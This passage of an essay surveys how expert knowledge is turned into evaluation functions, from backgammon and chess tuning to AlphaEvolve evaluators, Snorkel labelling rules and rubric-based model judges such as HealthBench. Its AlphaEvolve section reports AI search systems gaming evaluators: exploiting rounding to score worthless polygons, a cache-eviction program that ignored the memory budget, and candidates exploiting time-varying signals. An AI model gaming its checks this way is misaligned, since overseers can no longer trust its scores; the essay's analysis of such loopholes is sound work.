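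The table also shows that agreement with experts can be a misleading measure of playing strength. The last four versions chose the expert's move at rates within 1.5 percentage points of one another, yet their share of wins ranged from 41% to 54%. A simple count of disagreements gives a harmless one the same weight as one that loses the game.

Tesauro saw the difference when he played 20 games against a later network and lost 11–9. The network made at least one serious blunder in nine of the games but won five of those through lucky dice. He estimated that it would normally win only 35% to 40% of games against a player of about his strength.

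One early fault was that the network tended to put too many men on one point of the board. A single input recorded both that a move had newly occupied a point, which is often excellent, and that it had added men to a point already held, which often isn't. Training gave this input a large positive weight because of the first kind of move, so the second kind got the same bonus. Using separate inputs fixed the problem without any change to the labels.

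### Training on comparisons

Tesauro came to think that scoring moves was the wrong task for the expert. In his *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, the labels come from 400 games in which he played both sides. Each move he chose is treated as better than every other legal move, so the expert only has to play the games and doesn't have to score any moves.

A network that learns from pairs of positions could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by giving the network two identical halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number. The network then compares the two numbers. After training, either half works by itself as an evaluation function.

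On the largest and hardest group of test positions, the new method matched Tesauro's choice 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an older network trained on the same data to score moves. It won 64% of games against Gammontool, compared with 59% for the older network, and blundered less often. It needed about 300 weights instead of 8,000, and adding hidden units didn't help, so a weighted sum was enough once the labels matched the way the expert thinks. Tesauro later trained TD-Gammon on games against itself, partly to compare that approach with this kind of expert training.

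Comparison training also helped improve the chess computer Deep Blue, which lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 with weights that its team had largely set by hand. Gomboc and colleagues report that Tesauro applied comparison training to a database of expert positions and found that the weights for king safety were too low. The team raised them before the 1997 rematch, which Deep Blue won, and later analysis confirmed that the change was important.

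### Matching grandmasters without playing like them

Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had already shown how such fitting can go wrong. Jim, a member of the chess-programming forum TalkChess, has posted Deep Thought's tuning program with notes that its programmer, Andreas Nowatzyk, wrote in 2000. In 1988, the program adjusted about 100 weights using 868 grandmaster games. It used only the winners' moves and skipped the opening. In each position, it slightly raised the target score for the move the grandmaster had played and slightly lowered the targets for all the other legal moves. It then fitted the weights to these targets by least squares and repeated the process.

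With the fitted weights, Deep Thought matched the grandmasters' moves more often but did not play better. Nowatzyk concluded that agreement and strength "were not really the same thing". Making larger corrections for larger errors helped, but the scores of good and bad moves then moved closer together, and the program became erratic. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, although agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30.

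One likely cause is that a grandmaster's move is a rather poor label, because several moves may be equally good and the fitting procedure treats all but one as mistakes. Tony Marsland found in his own experiments that pushing the recommended move towards the top of the list worked well, but trying to make it beat every alternative was counterproductive. Deep Thought also looked at least nine moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) in real games, but the team could look only three ahead during the fitting. Some features came up so rarely in the 868 games that there was very little evidence for setting their weights.

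Others had mixed results with the same kind of data. Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's approach on the checkers program Chinook in 1990 but, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, never matched their hand-set weights. *Simulating Human Grandmasters* (David, van den Herik and colleagues, 2009) fitted 35 parameters to the moves of winning grandmasters, starting from random values. The best version chose the grandmaster's move only 32.4% of the time when looking one move ahead. Ten fitted versions then competed against one another over many generations, and the eventual winner outperformed Crafty, a former world computer champion. Low agreement with grandmasters was evidently compatible with strong play, though the competition also contributed to that strength.

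### Eleven weights and 649,698 positions

Gomboc and colleagues fitted the evaluation function of the chess program Crafty to grades of positions instead of moves. They took 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a periodical in which strong players annotate important games, and used the annotators' grades, on a seven-grade scale, as labels. Crafty's hand-tuned weights already reflected years of play against grandmasters.

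They first checked that tau measured something useful. The tau between Crafty's scores and the annotators' grades rose with each additional move Crafty looked ahead, from 0.21 at one move to 0.64 at ten. Since chess programs play better when they search deeper, a higher tau seemed to go with better decisions.

The researchers then set 11 important weights to 50, on a scale where a pawn is worth 100. This was far too low for a bishop or a knight, which Crafty valued at 300. They fitted the weights to a random sample of 32,768 positions and, at several stages of the fitting, played 400-game matches between the resulting version and the hand-tuned Crafty.

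| Rounds of fitting | Score against hand-tuned Crafty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 6.9% |
| 200 | 35.0% |
| 300 | 51.0% |
| 400 | 50.1% |
| 500 | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.5% |

After 300 rounds of fitting to the annotators' grades, the program had gone from hopeless to level with weights that had taken years to tune. Most of the improvement probably came from correcting the values of the bishop and knight, which any chess book gives. After that, tau kept rising but the results got worse, much as they had for Deep Thought. The decline is less certain than the rise, because chance alone moves a 400-game score by about two percentage points either way. The 44.6% looks like a real decline, but the 49.5% doesn't.

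A second experiment started from Crafty's own weights, and here increasing agreement clearly made the program play worse. The weight for king safety rose to almost four times its original value, while a related weight, which controls how differently the program treats the two kings, fell far below its original value. Together, these changes made Crafty put extreme emphasis on protecting its own king and disregard chances to attack its opponent's. After 125 rounds of fitting, its score in 60-game matches had fallen to 34%. When the researchers held these two weights fixed and fitted the other nine, the program played about as well as before.

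Gomboc and colleagues blamed the sample, which contained about twice as many positions where White was winning as where Black was, and few where Black was slightly better. Tau counts every pair equally, so the fitting procedure could raise it by getting the common grades right at the expense of the rare ones. They drew a new sample with 2,341 positions for each grade and each side to move, and the strange king-safety weights disappeared. Over 3,200 rounds, the program mostly played about as well as the original but never clearly surpassed it. The balanced sample probably caused the improvement, but the researchers had also reduced how far Crafty searched each position, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

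Even with the balanced sample, the fitting kept reducing Crafty's penalty for positions with many blocked pawns. Robert Hyatt, Crafty's author, had included the penalty because he knew that the program played such positions badly against humans. The annotators had no reason to mark these positions down, because they were judging who stood better and a blocked position isn't bad in itself. A builder who fits weights to expert labels has to make sure that the experts are answering the same question the system will have to answer.

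### Choosing which scenarios to label

A random sample of real scenarios is often a poor training set. Tesauro and Sejnowski found that positions from actual games mostly repeat a few common principles, so the network overlearned these and failed to learn the rare ones. They had to remove some of the familiar positions and add others that illustrated the missing principles.

Dawes's figure of 15 to 20 cases per feature gives a rough minimum of 45 to 60 plans for the three flood criteria, or 1,500 to 2,000 positions for Deep Thought's 100 features. But cases help to set a feature's weight only if the feature varies among them. If a feature appears in 2% of scenarios, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten examples of it. The builder should count the examples of each feature and look for more where they are scarce. If there aren't enough experts to label more, equal weights or weights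 obtained by asking experts directly may be better than fitted ones.

The sample needs bad scenarios as well as good ones. Tesauro notes that a network trained without bad alternatives tends to give everything a high score. Experts' own decisions provide few bad examples. In Othello, for instance, good players rarely lose a corner.

The builder should also check whether the labels depend on something irrelevant. Annotators in *Chess Informant* usually comment just after the player who stands better has moved. Of the positions they marked as winning for White, 153,182 had Black to move and only 1,720 had White to move. Fitting to these labels could produce a function that scores having the next move as a disadvantage, which it almost never is in chess. Gomboc and colleagues' balanced sample removed this pattern too.

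The most informative pairs to compare involve a trade-off. If one flood plan moves more people, costs less and blocks the roads for less time, the planners will prefer it whatever their weights are, so their answer provides no information about the weights. Plans A and B are a better pair, because A moves more people and B does better on the other two criteria. When features usually occur together, such as a rook on the seventh rank and a badly placed enemy king, the sample should also include positions that have one without the other. Drawing scenarios from many sources helps too, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly the same and add little. David and colleagues did this by taking a single position from each of 10,000 games.

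Some labels should be kept out of the fitting. If agreement keeps rising on the scenarios used for fitting but falls on the held-out ones, the weights have begun to fit chance features of the sample, and the fitting should stop. This check would probably not have caught Crafty's king-safety problem, because held-out positions from the same unbalanced collection would have favoured the same faulty weights. The problem showed up when the program played games. A builder in another field can test the fitted function in a similar way by running the optimiser on it, asking the experts to label the resulting scenarios, and refitting the weights with those labels included.

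## When results can replace the expert

Expert labels substitute for knowledge of how each decision turned out, which builders often can't get. If they can observe results easily, often and soon after each decision, they can fit the function to those results and may not need labels.

Results can't replace the expert in flood planning. A program learning from results would need far more floods than any city has, and each flood shows only how the chosen plan worked. A chess program can play thousands of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. Games are therefore the best place to see how much expert knowledge results can replace.

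### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied heavily on expert knowledge. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the computer's evaluation function as essentially a sum of feature values. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, up from 6,400 in the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996.

Deep Blue's evaluation of rooks on files shows the level of detail. For each file, the chip looked up a value in a table based on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities), how well the enemy blocked or guarded it (4), whether one of the player's own pawns was there (2), how many of the player's rooks were not stuck behind their own pawns (3), and how central the file was (4). The table therefore had 192 entries for each side, while the formula Shannon printed had eight weights in total. Deep Blue also gave a rook about half the value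 of an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, which the team considered critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

The team set the large majority of the weights by hand. A program called the evaluation function generator fixed the relationships within groups of weights, so the team did not have to choose each number separately. Automated tools helped in two places. The comparison training raised the weights for pawns sheltering the king, and another tool identified features whose exact weight seemed to make little difference. The team suspected that these features were missing some context and redesigned several of them, including rooks on files.

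The grandmaster Joel Benjamin became a consultant after beating a smaller version of the machine 2–0. He did most of the work on a book of about 4,000 opening positions. His main contribution to the evaluation function was to find positions where it failed. His test games exposed faults, and the team wrote new features to fix them. Finding these faults took far less of his time than labelling positions in bulk would have.

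The team spent most of the time between the two matches on the evaluation function. But they also more than doubled the number of chips, so the 1997 victory doesn't show how much the added knowledge helped.

### TD-Gammon and learning from the final score

Gerald Tesauro had already trained backgammon networks on expert labels. For TD-Gammon he dropped the labels. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, started with a network that had random weights and saw only the raw board. Its output, P, was an estimate of White's chance of winning. The network played both sides, choosing the move with the highest P for White and the lowest for Black. After each move, the training procedure adjusted the weights:

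change in weights = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Pₜ is the estimate for the current position, Pₜ₊₁ is the estimate one move later, and gₜ is the change in the weights that would raise Pₜ fastest. The step size α was 0.1 and λ was 0.7. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, the procedure raises the estimate for the earlier position, on the assumption that the later estimate is more accurate. It also raises the estimates for the positions before that, with the adjustment multiplied by 0.7 for each step back through the game. At the end, the actual result (1 or 0) replaces the next estimate. Apart from the rules, this result is the only outside information the network gets.

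Before training, the networks won about 1% of games against the commercial program Gammontool. The best ones finished as follows:

| Program | Source of training | Expert features | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-trained network | Over 15,000 positions with expert preferences | No | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Recorded expert games | Yes | 65% |
| Self-play network | Results of its own games | No | 66.2% |
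| Self-play network with Neurogammon's features | Results of its own games | Yes | 73% |

The first and third programs received the same description of the board, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of learning from expert labels against learning from game results. The self-play network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one. Tesauro's explanation is that a network imitating an expert may steer into complicated positions that the expert could handle but the network can't. A network that learns from its own games practises the positions its own style produces.

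Adding expert features then brought the program close to the 75% that Tesauro expected of human experts. It lost to Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, by only 18 games to 13. The features may not explain all of the improvement, because this network was also larger and trained for longer. Even so, expert features were clearly still useful without expert labels.

Labels also did better in simple positions. The journal version, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), includes a test on the last phase of the game, when both sides are only removing pieces from the board. Networks trained on about 1,700 of Tesauro's choices did better than small self-play networks, which needed tens of thousands of games to reach their best performance. Only the larger self-play networks caught up.

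A function that learns from results can also choose well when its estimates are inaccurate. In this phase, the networks' estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points, although good play usually depends on differences of 1 point or less. Tesauro gives an example of two moves that actually win 84.6% and 84.0% of the time. A network that scores them 71.9% and 62.1% picks the right move despite large errors, while one that scores them 84.2% and 84.3% picks the wrong move despite small errors. A builder who wants to read the scores as probabilities therefore has to test their accuracy separately.

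Results can also correct the experts. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of Google DeepMind recalls how AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study. A program trained to match expert labels would have been penalised for departing from the standard openings.

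### How Stockfish gave up its handwritten function

Stockfish had one of the best handwritten evaluation functions in chess, so it is a harder test for learned evaluation than Gammontool was. On 6 August 2020, its developers added a neural network alongside the old function. They reported that the network version scored 63% against the handwritten one in 60,000 fast games, a lead of 93 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. In 40,000 longer games, the lead was 89 points.

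At first Stockfish, the best program, used both the network and the handwritten function. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that it gained about 20 more points that month by using the network only when material was fairly balanced and the faster handwritten function otherwise. The developers then froze the handwritten function, hoping to find ideas in it for new network inputs, but this did not work.

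Stockfish's developers removed its classical evaluation function in July 2023, for reasons reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. By then the program used the function only for positions that were nearly decided, and removing it lowered the program's strength by about 2 Elo points, measured in three tests of 100,000 games each. The function also took up about a quarter of the program's code, so the small gain in strength didn't justify maintaining it. The developers were already tidying up after the removal on 13 July, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023), although a page of Stockfish's documentation, *Syzygy tablebases*, dates the removal to August.

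The same documentation describes the handwritten function as about 250 Elo points weaker, which means it would score about 19% against the network. This gap somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the developers kept improving the network after they froze the old function. The 2020 tests are a fairer comparison, and the network clearly won those too.

The network was trained on scores that a chess engine gave to millions of positions after looking some moves ahead, not directly on wins and losses, so some of the old handwritten knowledge may have reached it through those scores. For version 19, released in 2026, Stockfish used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, a program that learned from the results of games it played against itself.

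Meanwhile, people have gone back to designing features. In November 2025 the developers gave the network "threat inputs", which encode which pieces attack which others. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes more than half a year of work and a gain of about 14 Elo points in one test. Version 19 removed some of these features as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. Nobody sets their weights by hand, so experts only suggest features, and results in test games determine which ones stay.

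### Where results are late, rare or disputed

These programs could lose hundreds of thousands of games without harming anyone, and nobody disputed who had won. Most expert fields have neither advantage. A treatment may take years to show its effect on survival, and the flood that a plan was designed for may never happen. People may also disagree about whether an evacuation succeeded if everyone survived but many lost their livelihoods. A simulator can provide quick results, but experts have to build it, and the function will learn the simulator's mistakes.

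A field needs fewer results than backgammon did if experts supply the features. TD-Gammon's 40-unit network had to learn its own features and needed about 200,000 games. By Dawes's estimate of cases per feature, a few hundred patients with known outcomes can be enough to fit the weights for a short list of features, as they were in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease. Builders with a few hundred sound results should therefore usually ask experts for the features and fit the weights to the results. Builders with only a handful of results will have to rely on experts for the weights as well.

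*Janus* (2026) automates a version of this for scientific problems where each true result takes substantial resources to obtain. A language model writes a proxy evaluator as a short program. The method uses the available results to set the program's coefficients and thresholds, and to decide whether to keep the evaluator or replace it with a new one. The search can then use the proxy for most candidates and run the true test on only a few.

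If people disagree about what success is, more data won't help, because someone has to define success before any result can count as good or bad. Experts then have to write the reward function instead of the value function.

### Writing the evaluator for AlphaEvolve

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes variations on a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. No expert has to judge the thousands of candidates. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, explains that the user supplies the evaluator and AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

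Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems, usually with at most a few hours of preparation for each. The system improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Expert knowledge helped even with a reliable evaluator. One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had found 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but had not found it after months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues advised AlphaEvolve to look for nearly symmetrical arrangements with most points close to the edge, and it found 112 within days. In their experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

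AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding loopholes in the evaluators. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, describes a case in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted polygons in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers round off most decimals, so the evaluator accepted distances that were almost exactly equal. AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in virtually the same place.

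This works because two points that almost coincide are almost equally far from any other point. If the evaluator ignores differences below a billionth, four corners within a ten-billionth of one another will pass as equidistant from any fifth. A worthless polygon therefore received a perfect score. Tao recommends exact arithmetic where possible, and otherwise scoring each candidate by the worst case the rounding allows.

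The team took that precaution with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. Each candidate is a list of positions along the way, so an evaluator that checked only those positions would miss a sofa that cut through the wall between two of them. The team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible area.

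The evaluator used during a search can be rougher if a separate check follows at the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used ordinary rounded arithmetic to search for a better limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. It then recalculated the winning solution with exact fractions, rounding any remaining quantities so that they could not favour the result.

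Some loopholes are simple omissions. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, to find rules for choosing which parts of a text a language model should drop from its working memory. The evaluator never checked that what remained fitted the memory budget, and the search found a program that dropped nothing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one such program can ruin a whole run, because its inflated score makes it a parent of later candidates.

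An evaluator that tests too little is harder to notice. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those grids but was inconsistent on the rest.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to search for something close to an evaluation function. Geometers remove the sharp points and crossings of a shape by modifying it repeatedly, and they want a score that keeps falling, because that would prove that the process ends. Bérczi chose 26 features for the search to combine into such a score.

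In the first few runs, some candidates exploited signals that changed with time, such as a count that grew as the process went on. A score based on that count can fall at every step without measuring the shape. Bérczi restricted the inputs and ran the search about eleven times, adding harder shapes whenever a candidate passed too easily. One function had no failures on 71 test shapes, but a counterexample then disproved a conjecture based on it. Bérczi extended the test to 100 shapes, and a new function passed them all.

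Bérczi also had to change the definition of success to allow the score to stay level for a while before it fell, because long plateaus are typical of these shapes. Most of the project's time went into revising the tests, features and penalties until a high score reflected what a geometer was looking for.

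## Having programs and language models apply the experts' criteria

AlphaEvolve's evaluators could score thousands of candidates because a program can check exactly whether three points form an isosceles triangle. In most fields, experts have criteria that no program can check exactly. For example, a doctor may want an answer to warn a patient about bleeding, and that warning can be worded in many ways. The older method for handling such criteria combines the votes of many rough rules, and the newer one uses a language model to check which criteria each scenario meets.

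### Rules that vote on a label

In Snorkel, a system Stanford researchers developed from 2016 onwards, experts provide "labelling functions", short programs that each assign a label to a scenario. The functions can be crude and can contradict one another, because Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is and weights its labels accordingly.

Suppose a nurse wants to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and about half are urgent. The nurse writes three rules. A patient then asks for more blood pressure tablets, says there is no hurry, and mentions some chest pain.

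| Rule | Vote on this message | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent if the message mentions chest pain, bleeding or trouble breathing, otherwise routine | Urgent | 90% |
| Routine if the message asks for a repeat prescription, otherwise urgent | Routine | 70% |
| Routine if the patient says there is no hurry, otherwise urgent | Routine | 65% |

Nobody has labelled any messages, so the accuracies have to come from how often the rules agree. Two rules with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of this is:

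ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the first and second rules agree on 66% of messages, the first and third on 62%, and the second and third on 56%. If every rule does better than guessing, only the accuracies in the table fit all three agreement rates.

The first rule's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 that the message is urgent. The other two give odds of 7 to 3 and 13 to 7 that it is routine. Multiplying the odds that it is urgent gives 9 × 3/7 × 7/13, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a probability of 68%. A simple majority vote would have classified the message as routine.

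These estimates go wrong if the rules share mistakes. Two rules that look for nearly the same words will agree even when both are wrong, which makes them seem more accurate than they are. Snorkel can allow for such overlaps, but a person or an algorithm has to find them first. Snorkel then uses the combined votes to train an ordinary classifier, which can learn from words that none of the rules mention.

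Ratner, Bach and colleagues compared writing rules with hand labelling in *Snorkel* (2017). People new to the system spent about two and a half hours writing rules to recognise married couples in news articles. The resulting classifiers had an average F1 of 30.4 out of 100, against 20.9 for classifiers trained on seven hours of hand labelling. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that are flagged. Individual results ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so a lot depended on who wrote the rules. Recognising a married couple takes no special expertise, so the study is better evidence about writing rules than about capturing expert knowledge.

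Google adapted the system and reported in 2019 that the resulting classifiers matched ones trained on tens of thousands of hand-labelled examples. In *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), Ryan Smith and colleagues replaced the code inside the rules with questions to a language model. The nurse could now ask "Does the patient describe a new symptom?" without listing every symptom.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

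Experts who write a rubric give each criterion a number of points, negative for things an answer should avoid. A model judge reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is:

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

For example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin might forget last night's tablet and ask what to do. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a real criterion that deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose after a missed one. The other criteria and points below are made up for illustration.

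| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed tablet and take tonight's as usual | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests telling the clinic that monitors the dose | +5 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding or a clot that need urgent care | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Asks whether the patient has missed other doses | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | Not met | Met |
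| Score | | 13/20 = 0.65 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

Answer A correctly wins. But suppose answer C only tells the patient to ring a pharmacist. It meets none of the criteria and scores 0, so the dangerous answer B beats this harmless one. Because a rubric is a weighted sum, thoroughness can make up for bad advice, just as a low cost could make up for a flood plan that moved nobody. Rejecting any answer that recommends the double dose would fix this case. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, calls this kind of scoring compensatory and requires answers to reach a threshold instead.

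Asking a judge for one overall grade seems to work worse than having it apply the experts' criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026) tested judges of personal health assistants against six clinical experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.431 for a judge that graded answers as a whole and 0.787 for one that worked through yes-or-no criteria. Doctors also often disagree when they give overall grades. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark in which physicians scoring final diagnoses gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

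### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is the best-known medical rubric benchmark. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. *Medmarks* (2026) notes that language models wrote most of the conversations, based on types of situation that physicians listed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether responses met the criteria.

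OpenAI tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians who had checked the same answers against the same criteria. The judge's macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", was 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for the judge and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. Google's Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, can judge about as well. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma and 0.672 for the physicians.

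So, at least for this task, the model judge can replace a physician about as well as another physician could. That standard is lower than it sounds, because physicians fairly often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

The test also compared the judge's verdicts with physicians' verdicts only on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians had validated. One such criterion is whether an answer directs an emergency to hospital. Most of the benchmark's 48,562 criteria apply to a single conversation. The judge may well read those just as accurately, but the published agreement figures don't measure this. They also don't measure whether a second physician would have written the same criteria or given them the same points.

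Other people can apply an existing rubric to systems its writers never considered. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI-written summaries at the top of the results against their rubrics. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%). Some rubrics listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that a response might make, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained it.

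Grading the 41,180 criteria at one minute each would have taken a physician about 686 hours, and none of the researchers who hand-coded data for the study had clinical training. The low score for completeness needs some caution because physicians wrote these criteria for a chatbot in conversation, which can ask questions and go into detail, whereas the summaries averaged 283 words.

### When the judge or the set-up changes

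HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, replaces the invented conversations with real ones. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Answers written by physicians scored 0.437, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 0.590. The physicians had unlimited time and access to the internet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

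The chatbot's higher score may not mean that it gives better advice than doctors. A rubric gives credit for every point an answer covers, but a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out whatever the colleague already knows. The benchmark's scoring includes an adjustment for length, which *InclusionMed* (2026) also uses because length can influence automated judges. The adjustment removes some of the advantage of long answers, but a short answer still gets no credit for points it omits. In addition, OpenAI wrote the benchmark, makes the winning chatbot and supplies the judge.

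Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results show how much the choice of judge matters. They work for TietAI, whose medical system scored 0.627 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge and 0.659 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference of 0.032 is almost as large as the system's 0.037 lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco consider too small to be decisive. The TietAI system runs on Gemini models, so the Google judge may have favoured answers in a familiar style, or it may score every system more leniently.

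The way the testing software handled follow-up questions made an even bigger difference. In 115 of the 525 cases the clinician asks a follow-up question, and the standard software passed on only the last message. A system could receive "now give me a table" without the earlier messages explaining what the table was about. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, an earlier version of their system gained five or six points, depending on the judge.

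*MeditronFO* describes a similar problem with the original HealthBench. When a different judge graded the answers, an open model scored higher with little reasoning than OpenAI had reported for it with a lot of reasoning. The gap between judges also varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant from the scores wouldn't correct it. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge, and replacing the judge in effect changes the evaluation function.

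Evaluations can depend less on a model judge by giving part of its work to ordinary code. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 100 tasks in patients' electronic records, such as following up an abnormal test result. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. A program can check whether the agent placed the right order in the record, so a model judge with a rubric is needed only for the reasoning and the written notes.

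Penalties deserve particular attention when experts write a rubric. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two commercial benchmarks, on pathology reports and clinical-trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models. Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, so leaving out penalties does more harm.

### Forum AI's method

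HealthBench's physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. In October 2026 Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI described how to build one set of standards that a judge can apply to any answer in a field. They started with news, where they wanted to know whether chatbots cite good sources and present politics neutrally.

Senior experts first discussed the same chatbot answers in interviews adapted from cognitive task analysis. A small internal group turned the transcripts into draft standards, each with a rating scale, and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently.

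The standards for neutrality became a flowchart. It first classifies the user's request, because a one-sided essay is neutral if the user asked for the case for one side, and refusing to write it counts as a failure. The standards for sources put each citation in one of six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag state-controlled outlets. A formula from the experts turns the categories and flags into a score from 0 to 100.

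Next, a largely separate group of experts used the standards to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The engineers built the model judge only after this was done. They compared its judgements with the experts' labels, revised it where it did worst, and repeated this until it stopped improving or agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. The standards stayed fixed throughout, so the engineers couldn't improve the results by redefining neutrality. Ordinary code handled the steps that needed no judgement, such as adding up the score.

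Each row in the table below is based on 99 to about 160 held-out items. The middle column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when experts agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The team wanted an alpha of at least 0.67.

| Judgement | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against the experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
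| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean of answers that aren't neutral | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results for the judge, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, because alpha corrects for chance and F1 doesn't. The 0.81 also gives more weight to common types of source, and it falls to 0.75 if all six types count equally.

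Goldfarb and colleagues then asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own judges of source quality. The agents got a short description of the task and some examples, but no expert standards or labels, and they could revise their work once.

| Measure | Judge with expert guidance | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources as experts do (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
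| Spotting the same bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers as experts do (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on the 100-point scale | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Expert guidance clearly helped, but the comparison somewhat favours it, because the experts had decided what counted as a bad source and the agents had to guess. A person without the standards might have done badly too. A fairer comparison would be with a model that reads the finished standards but gets no further fitting, since anyone could set that up in an afternoon. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the written standards and how much from the expert labels. Even the guided judge agreed only weakly with the experts about which whole answers had better sources.

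All five authors list Forum AI as an affiliation, and the company has an interest in showing that expert-built judges work. The paper argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own work. The same concern applies to Forum AI's evaluation of its own judge, so an outside test would be worth more than another internal one.

Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri at Amazon tried a similar method with less success at first. In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, they had a language model draft the criteria from experts' comments on workplace training materials. On 13 samples, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the experts' ratings and were slightly higher. The sample is very small and the criteria were due for further rounds of revision, but the result suggests that criteria can look reasonable and still need a lot of adjustment to match experts'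 ratings.

### Judging research proposals

The hardest published test of model judges is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Models that could do this might replace some of the feedback that researchers now give one another.

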